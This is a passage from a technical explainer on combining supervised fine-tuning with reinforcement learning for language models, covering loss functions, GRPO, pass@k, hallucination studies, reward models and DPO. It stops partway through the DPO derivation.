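# Combining supervised learning with reinforcement learning fine-tuning: the case for it, and the problems of reward design and exploration

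## What are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fine-tuning?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning are two ways to further train an AI model that already has broad abilities. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce examples of good work written by people or a stronger model. In RL fine-tuning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, commonly use SFT first and then RL.

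### Pretraining and the policy

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates a passage by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and adding it to the text. The model learns to do this in pretraining, by predicting the next token in web pages, books and code. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says that pretraining typically uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

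A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, received the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

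Both kinds of fine-tuning treat the model as a policy, the RL term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, $x$, and the action is the output, $y$. The policy is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.04.

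### The supervised loss

The training data for SFT consist of demonstrations. Each one pairs a prompt $x$ with an output $y^*$ that the model should imitate. Training then lowers a number called the loss, which for one demonstration of $T$ tokens is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $y^*_t$ is the demonstration's token at position $t$, and $y^*_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The sum equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole demonstrated output. For the three-token answer above, using natural logarithms, the terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, which add up to about 3.22. The third token contributes most of the loss because the model gave it only a 10% chance, so training has the most to correct there. A model that gave every demonstrated token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

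During SFT, the model doesn't generate its own text. It predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something different. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates the method to behaviour cloning, an older technique that trains a system to copy an expert's actions. The formula doesn't measure quality, so a demonstration with a mistake influences the model just as a flawless one does.

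### The reinforcement learning objective

RL fine-tuning raises an objective instead of lowering a loss. In its common form the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of prompts without answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The subscript $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ means that, unlike in SFT, the model itself generates the outputs in the average. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for output $y$ on prompt $x$. It may come from a reward model, which predicts human judgements, or from a verifier, which checks the output against some criterion.

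The second term is the KL penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before RL, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is for moving away from it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) apply the penalty to each output by subtracting $\beta \log\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ from its reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an output that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model loses about 0.23 from its reward.

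Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty term to keep the model's choices varied and to hold the policy within the range of outputs where the reward model's predictions are still valid. In their work on writing style, it also helped define the task, because the human judges rated style while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. When they used a classifier of positive sentiment as the reward, a looser penalty led to higher scores and less natural text.

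Some recent work drops the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), on mathematical reasoning with tools, does so to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does so while taking its rewards from a rule-based verifier. This seems reasonable where a program checks the answer, because there is no learned reward model whose range the policy could leave, but the other reasons for the penalty still apply.

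### One step of reinforcement learning

SFT can compute directly how each parameter affects the loss. RL cannot do the same with a reward, because a test suite that returns "pass" or "fail" offers no slope to follow. Policy gradient methods get round this with an identity:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

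Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes output $y$ more probable. SFT takes this step when $y$ is a demonstration, while RL takes it when $y$ is an output the model sampled itself, and multiplies the step by the reward.

Raw rewards make poor multipliers. If all of them are positive, training pushes up every sampled output, the bad ones included, and relies on the good ones rising faster. Practical methods therefore subtract a baseline, and what remains is the advantage: how much better an output scored than the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm from 2017, estimates the baseline with a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average score of several attempts at the same prompt.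 One step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample a group of rollouts for each from the current policy. A rollout is one complete output.
2. Score every rollout.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. Update the parameters so that the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and the tokens of the others less so. A clipping rule, taken over from PPO, limits how much the policy gains from a large change in any token's probability.

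The next step starts with fresh rollouts from the updated policy. Learning from the current model's own outputs is called on-policy learning.

If a model generates four rollouts for a maths question and a verifier finds that only the first has the correct final answer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training makes a needless step in the correct solution more likely and a sound first line in a wrong solution less likely.

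If all four rollouts had been right, or all four wrong, every score would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general result for right-or-wrong rewards. The update from one question points from the average wrong rollout towards the average right one, and the group's standard deviation scales it. The scale is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the group is unanimous. From recorded solve rates on 215,608 maths problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, so the computation used to generate them would produce no learning signal.

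DeepSeekMath's own run was larger, with 64 rollouts per question on about 144,000 questions. Its rewards came from a reward model, and $\beta$ was 0.04. The 7-billion-parameter model had already gone through SFT, and RL raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### The two signals compared

A 500-token demonstration gives the model 500 targets, one for each token, while a 500-token rollout usually receives a single score for the whole output. If that score can only be 0 or 1, it carries at most one bit of information. With only one score per rollout, it takes many rollouts to determine which of the model's choices mattered. DeepSeekMath also tests a finer reward that scores each step of the reasoning.

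The two updates are nonetheless calculated in similar ways, as *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) showed. In supervised training, the correction at each position is the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the demonstrated word. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, replaces the demonstrated word with the word the model chose and multiplies the correction by the advantage. A rollout with an advantage of +1 therefore works like a demonstration. One with an advantage of −0.58 works as a weaker example of what to avoid, a kind of example that ordinary SFT lacks.

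Supervised fine-tuning and RL fine-tuning differ greatly in where their training text comes from. Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, which can contain solutions that the model would almost never have produced, while RL can only reward solutions that appear in the model's rollouts.

### Entropy and pass@k

So it matters how varied the rollouts are. The standard measure of this is entropy, which is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ for a choice among options with probabilities $p_i$, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A model that splits its next token evenly between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that picks the first word 99% of the time has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. A policy with entropy near zero almost always makes the same choice, so it would answer the maths question the same way four times, get four equal rewards and learn nothing from them.

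Pass@k measures success over several tries: it is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ answers and looking for a correct one gives a noisy estimate, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) drew a larger number $n$ (200 per programming task), counted the $c$ answers that passed the tests, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

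The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. For the four rollouts above, one of which is correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 samples pass, so pass@1 is also 0.25, while pass@10 is above 0.94.

The gap between pass@1 and pass@k depends on how much a model's answers vary, as well as on its skill. If a model gives the same answer to a problem every time, extra tries don't help and the two scores are equal. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore have quite different pass@10 scores.

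### A short history of the pairing

In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook were training small text generators. Supervised training taught the models to imitate text word by word, but researchers graded the results with automatic scores for whole texts, such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. Their method, MIXER, began with supervised training and then replaced it with REINFORCE a few words at a time, starting from the end of each sentence. With the whole-text score as the reward, MIXER raised the BLEU score for German–English translation from 17.74 to 20.73.

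The most famous early example was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It began by imitating 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict an expert's move 57% of the time. It then played against earlier versions of itself for a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) report in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that the RL policy won more than 80% of its games against the supervised one. But the supervised policy worked better when the full program used it to search ahead through possible moves. They suggest this is because people pick a diverse set of promising moves, while RL settles on the single best one.

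Unlike Go, most tasks have no clear winner. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people's comparisons of pairs of clips one or two seconds long. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to a pretrained language model in 2019, and at OpenAI Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, developed it into a method that others copied for years. They ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000, and ran RL on another 31,000. Human raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

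The emphasis shifted again in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model trained with large-scale RL to reason at length before it answers. Much of the work that followed based its rewards on automatic checks of correctness. This approach is now known as RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and DeepSeek-R1 popularised it in 2025. According to Lambert, the focus in 2026 has moved to agents, whose rollouts can run over many turns.

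## Why do labelled examples fall short when quality is hard to define?

The supervised loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated output. This is enough when the demonstration is the only good answer, but it causes problems when a prompt has many equally good outputs, when people can recognise a good output but can't write one, or when people disagree about what is good.

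### Many good outputs, one label

Suppose a prompt asks when the First World War ended, and the demonstration reads "The war ended in 1918." Model A gives this sentence a probability of 0.5 and puts the other 0.5 on "It was over in 1918." Model B also gives the demonstration 0.5, but puts the rest on "The war ended in 1921." Both have a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.693, even though model A is always right and model B is wrong half the time. A reward of 1 for the correct year and 0 for any other would average 1 for model A and 0.5 for model B.

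The loss can even rank models in the wrong order. A model C that gives the demonstration a probability of 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 over correct paraphrases never gives a wrong answer, but its loss is 0.916, which is worse than model B's. Training has a similar flaw. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the demonstration's probability lowers the total for all other answers. SFT lowers the probability of model A's paraphrase as much as that of model B's false date.

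RL can reward any good answer, however it is worded. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, presents this as the diversity argument for RL but doubts it, because supervised learning works very well in practice. The example partly supports this doubt. If a second annotator had written the paraphrase, model A's average loss would still be 0.693, while model B's would be infinite, because model B gives that sentence zero probability. With enough demonstrations, the model that best matches the full range of what annotators write has the lowest loss. Few datasets have many demonstrations for each prompt, but a model can learn much of that range from similar prompts.

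Still, in real training runs, loss can get worse while quality improves. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes through the demonstrations. The models were overfitting after the first pass, judged by their loss on held-out demonstrations. But further passes improved human ratings, so stopping at the lowest loss would have produced a model that people liked less.

### Recognising good work without being able to write it

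A demonstration is only as good as its annotator can make it. Many people can tell a funny joke from a dull one, or a clear explanation from a muddled one, without being able to write the better of the two. Researchers call this difference in difficulty between judging and writing the generation-verification gap. In these cases the label is a mediocre answer, but SFT trains the model to imitate it as if it were perfect. If the model already gives some probability to a better answer, training lowers that probability.

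Levine argues in *Offline RL and Large Language Models* that a model trained to predict human text favours the right answer to a maths problem only to the extent that people typed wrong answers less often. Its training rewards sounding like a person as much as being correct. Levine gives the example of tech support conversations in which one expert is good at calming angry customers and another is good with display drivers. Imitation can copy each expert, but a method that learns from outcomes can find that customers in a good mood put up with longer repairs, and combine the two skills to solve a case that neither expert solved.

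A model trained to imitate annotators can still outperform them. If each annotator gets 30% of questions wrong, but they miss different questions and give different wrong answers, the most common answer to a question will usually be right. A model that learns to give that answer will outscore every annotator. But it won't learn a skill that all the annotators lack.

The InstructGPT project offers a rough comparison of demonstrations and rankings, since the same team of about 40 contractors produced both. Ouyang and colleagues report that human raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time. That fits the idea that people's judgements contain something their writing lacks, but it isn't a clean test, because InstructGPT was trained on the rankings as well as all the SFT model's data.

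### When people disagree

If seven out of ten annotators answer a certain kind of question briefly and three answer it at length, the loss is lowest when the model writes a short answer 70% of the time and a long one 30%. The model then chooses between them at random, so a user who wants a short answer gets a long one three times in ten. Nothing in any single demonstration shows that the annotator's style was a matter of taste.

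Such disagreement is common even among carefully chosen and instructed people. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators had passed a screening test and could discuss difficult cases with the researchers in a chat room. When they ranked outputs, they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Replacing labels with scores doesn't settle the disagreement. A reward based on the majority's taste would teach the model to write the short answer every time, which suits only seven of the ten people. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledges that following the average annotator may be undesirable, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group whose preferences should carry more weight. This case is therefore a weaker argument for RL than the first two, but it does show that someone has to decide whose judgement counts,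 a decision that is made by default when a model is trained on a collection of demonstrations.

### Learning from mistakes

Goldberg finds a second argument for RL more convincing than the one about diversity. Demonstrations give only positive feedback, while a scorer can also mark an answer as wrong. In learning theory this makes a large difference. For example, a learner who sees 4, 8 and 12 might conclude that the rule is "even numbers" when it is actually "multiples of four". Seeing more multiples of four will never correct the mistake, because they fit both rules. But if the learner can ask about 6, a truthful teacher has to say no.

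SFT lowers the probability of wrong answers, since it lowers the probability of everything except the demonstration. But it can't single out the wrong answer that the model being trained tends to give, and demonstrators rarely know what that answer is. RL samples answers from the model and lowers the probability of the specific mistakes that turn up.

The argument supports scoring in general more than RL in the narrow sense. Goldberg counts any method with an external scoring function as RL, and one reader of the post asked whether a supervised loss on preferences would do the same job. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which came out a month later, works much like that. It trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, without needing a separate reward model or fresh rollouts.

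### Does imitation teach a model to make things up?

Goldberg's third argument, which he considers the most important, comes from John Schulman's talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead inventor of PPO, argued that supervised learning isn't enough to prevent hallucination, where language models produce fluent but false statements.

The argument concerns questions that the model must answer from what it learned in pretraining. When an annotator writes the correct answer to such a question, SFT strengthens the link between question and answer if the model already has the fact. If it doesn't, SFT still trains the model to give the answer. The model may simply memorise that one fact, which does little harm. But fine-tuning is meant to teach general behaviour, and such examples demonstrate answering confidently without the knowledge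 to support the answer. The annotator can't avoid this by writing "I don't know" where the model lacks the fact, because the annotator can't tell which facts the model has. Under RL, made-up answers are usually wrong and so score badly.

In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning small public models on answers from OpenAI's models. Goldberg concludes that because a small model contains different facts from the OpenAI model, it would learn to make up answers when only the OpenAI model has the relevant facts, and to decline to answer when only the small model has them.

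A commenter on Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's own data seemed to show the opposite. In the figures OpenAI published with InstructGPT, the hallucination rate was 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT model and 17.2% for InstructGPT, so RL had apparently made hallucination worse. Another commenter replied that SFT had this advantage only at the largest model size.

A better reply is that these figures come from tasks such as summarising, where a hallucination is a statement that the supplied text doesn't contain, whereas Schulman's argument is about questions with no supplied text. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is more relevant, and it ranks the models differently. GPT-3 scored 0.224, the SFT model 0.206 and InstructGPT 0.413, where higher is better. The earlier figures therefore show that RL can increase one kind of fabrication, but they don't refute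 the argument about missing knowledge. Neither set of figures isolates the cause that Schulman proposed; isolating it took experiments that varied what the model already knew.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, short factual questions, repeating each one 170 times with varied prompts. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the resulting models on new questions.

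The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and got worse as they learned them. A simple formula described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same fraction for unknown facts. If half the set is known and half is unknown, a model would score about 40.6% after learning the known half, then drop to about 36.4% after learning the unknown half too.

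The harm depended heavily on how long the model was trained. When training stopped at the best score on a validation set, after 5 to 10 passes, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts had fallen from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model had always answered correctly.

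This last result is a little strange if SFT merely teaches a habit of answering, because the model had the facts and lost the ability to produce them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which fine-tuning a model on new people quickly damaged what it had learned about others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by teaching models the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. With a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the invented places had realistic names and by no more than 4 when they had codes. If the cause were a learned habit of answering without knowledge, the two kinds of name should have done equal harm.

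Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. They reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to about 2 without RL, by adding a penalty for drifting away from an earlier snapshot of the model. The model still learned the new facts. These findings account for much of what Gekhman and colleagues measured, but they are less relevant to Schulman's claim, which concerns questions the model had never been able to answer.

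*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions with three labelling schemes. When every label was the correct answer, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions were labelled "I don't know", it gave that response to unfamiliar test questions instead. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned regardless of familiarity, it declined about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. In effect, a model answers unfamiliar questions the way its unfamiliar training examples were labelled. The same held for RL, where the model guessed or abstained depending on how the reward treated abstaining.

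Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested longer answers. They split each demonstration into separate claims, checked which ones the base model could recall, and varied the share of known claims while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. They then asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model for biographies of 500 people:

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims with support |
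|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Each of the three training sets contained 302 refusals, so the extra refusals in the first row came from the change in the other labels. This is good evidence for Schulman's mechanism, in which demonstrations that go beyond a model's knowledge teach it to answer anyway. However, the most careful model also made far fewer true claims. The benefit appeared only when all the claims were known, and results hardly differed between half known and none known.

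More ordinary training data didn't help in the same study. After SFT on Tülu 3, a much larger dataset, 34.4% of the claims in the model's biographies had support, compared with 36.0% after ordinary SFT on the small dataset. Lin, Gao and colleagues found in *FLAME* that SFT on more factual responses doesn't necessarily make a model more factual either, which makes sense if the extra facts are ones the model lacks.

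Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds" and that developers must therefore use RL for questions of knowledge. The argument has held up fairly well, but the conclusion is too strong because it assumes that nobody can find out what the model knows. Kang and Becker and their colleagues found out by asking the model many times, then wrote labels to match what it knew. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is currently too resource-intensive for large datasets, so RL may still be more practical.

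### Guessing after reinforcement learning

Becker and colleagues also measured OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public versions from each stage of training. The share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 30.7% after SFT to 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after RL with verifiable rewards. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 to 229 over the same stages. Most of the change came with DPO, which fits the earlier point that comparing good and bad outputs matters more than the choice of algorithm. On a broader set of topics, the three versions scored about the same, at 77.9%, 76.6% and 78.5%.

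Even so, some of the newest commercial models guess often. AA-Omniscience, a test run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

Both models come from OpenAI, which uses RL heavily, so RL alone doesn't stop a model from guessing. More knowledge doesn't either, since Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test. Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest one possible reason: a model learns to guess if "I don't know" earns no more reward than a wrong answer. Pretraining and SFT could contribute too.

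### Compounding error

Imitation would have another weakness even if every label were perfect. Demonstrations cover the situations an expert gets into, but a learner's mistakes can lead it into others. ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, learned from human driving. People rarely stray far from the road, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get back onto it.

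Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed in 2010 how mistakes add up when a policy imitates an expert. Suppose that the policy has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake at each step of a task with $T$ steps, as long as it stays in situations the expert would have reached. If it recovers from each mistake at once, it will make $\varepsilon T$ bad steps on average. If it never recovers from its first mistake, every later step is bad as well, and the average total grows roughly with $\varepsilon T^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the average is 0.1 bad steps in the first case and about 4.9 in the second. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first number and nearly quadruples the second.

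A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, an expert labels the right action for every situation the learner reached, and training continues on the old and new labels together. After a few rounds, the data include the learner's typical mistakes and how to recover from them. The labels are still demonstrations, but they now cover on-policy situations.

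SFT of a language model has the same mismatch, because the model learns to continue demonstrations but in use has to continue its own text. A wrong number early in a calculation can spoil everything that follows.

But the worst case assumes that the learner can't recover, which is often false for text. Pretraining data contain varied writing, including many errors and corrections, so a flawed paragraph is less unfamiliar to a language model than a ditch was to ALVINN. The model can also correct a wrong figure in the next sentence, and many word choices don't affect whether the answer is right. The driving analogy is closer for agents that act on files or websites, because writing another sentence can't restore a deleted file. DAgger is harder to apply to text when the experts are human, because they would have to read and correct large numbers of half-finished answers.

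### Where labels work well

Labelled examples work best when the prompt contains everything the answer needs, as in summarising, translating or extracting names from a document. The annotator and the model then have the same information, so missing knowledge mostly stops being a problem. Goldberg considers supervised training very effective for such tasks, and the SFT model's 7.8% hallucination rate on them supports this.

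Labelled examples also work well for teaching style and format. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a common view that SFT mainly brings out abilities from pretraining, and cites work in which about 1,000 examples were enough to turn a model into a capable assistant. On this view, the examples teach the model how to present what it learned in pretraining.

Factual labels can also help if the model already partly knows the facts. Gekhman and colleagues got their best result, 43.6%, by training on facts that the model sometimes got right. Training only on facts it always got right gave 40.5%. The labels seem to have helped the model recall partly known facts more reliably.

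Labels suit the task of deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. Goldberg proposes training a model to do this with supervised learning, then using it to compare another model's answers with human ones. The second model would then get full marks for a correct paraphrase but not for an answer with a false date.

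## How can a reward take the place of a label?

With RL fine-tuning, people do not have to write a good answer to every prompt, but they still have to decide what makes an answer good. They can do this by comparing outputs, writing tests, listing criteria or marking individual steps. These methods differ in how much effort they take and in what must be true for the resulting score to be meaningful.

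### Comparisons and a reward model

People score outputs inconsistently, since one person's 6 out of 10 may be another's 8. Researchers therefore often show them two outputs and ask which is better, then train a reward model on these choices to produce scores. They usually build the reward model from a copy of the SFT model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number.

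The Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ on prompt $x$. If the reward model scores them 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer $y_1$ 73% of the time, which is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72). Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

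Training raises the probability that the formula gives to the choices people made. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first output and 1.31 if they chose the second. This is still supervised learning, but the labels are choices instead of answers.

To collect comparisons for InstructGPT faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine outputs at once. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap a great deal, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore trained on each prompt's pairs together. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, because training a larger one could be unstable.

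In a separate test, their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators who had supplied the training data, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. The annotators agreed with one another about as often, so there was little room to do better. An earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

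Once trained, a reward model can score any number of new outputs without a person. But the comparisons used to train it take a lot of human work to collect. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of annotators' time. RL on their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, RL took about 12 times as much computation as SFT, but the two together used less than 2% as much as pretraining.

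### What disagreement does to the scores

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each output has one true score and that people's choices vary randomly around it. If people want different things, the reward model still has to give each output a single score.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imagined chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that an answer is 1 point better for 80% of users if it leaves out the grant, and 10 points better for the other 20% if it mentions it. On average, mentioning the grant is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points. But a comparison records only which answer the user preferred, so the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of the time.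 The reward model then scores the other answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and RL trains the chatbot to leave the grant out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained this way ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by its average probability of beating the other possible outputs. The score doesn't reflect how much each person cares. As in an election, people can have a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

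The scores don't show the disagreement either. An 80–20 split between two groups with firm opposing views produces the same gap in scores as an 80–20 split among people who are all slightly unsure. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that predicts a range of scores for each output, since a wide range can indicate a conflict. Collecting several opinions on the same pair would also help, but Ouyang and colleagues had only one annotator judge most of their comparisons, to save money.

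### What people preferred in 2020 and 2022

Two projects at OpenAI provided the best-known early evidence that training on comparisons produces outputs people like better. In one, Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. They trained SFT models to imitate these summaries, then trained other models with RL, using a reward model trained on people's comparisons.

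People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RL model to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from an SFT model ten times larger to the Reddit users' only 43% of the time. The small RL model therefore surpassed the demonstrations that the larger SFT model had learned from. When annotators rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave the top mark to 45% of those from a 6.7-billion-parameter RL model, compared with 20% of those from an SFT model of the same size and 23% of the Reddit users'.

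Part of this advantage came from the RL models writing longer summaries, which covered more of each post. Correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 percentage points, which left the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%.

A bigger problem is that the two methods learned from data of different quality. Reddit users wrote the demonstrations casually, whereas trained and paid annotators made the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from RL and how much from better human data.

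InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to the full range of requests from OpenAI's customers. The largest InstructGPT model won 73% of comparisons against the SFT model, 85% against the original GPT-3, and 71% against GPT-3 with examples of the task in its prompt. A separate group of annotators, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

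Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks. These models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the ordinary SFT model. One likely reason is that public datasets tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification, while about 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas. The choice of labels therefore made a large difference even without RL.

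### Direct preference optimisation

Training with a reward model is complicated. PPO, for example, needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a network that estimates the baseline, and the policy has to generate new outputs throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train on comparisons with only the policy and the reference model.

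Their derivation starts from the RL objective with a KL penalty. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy therefore takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward outputs. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would require a sum over every possible output, so the formula is hard to use directly. But it can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy:

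$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels out. The resulting loss, for a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

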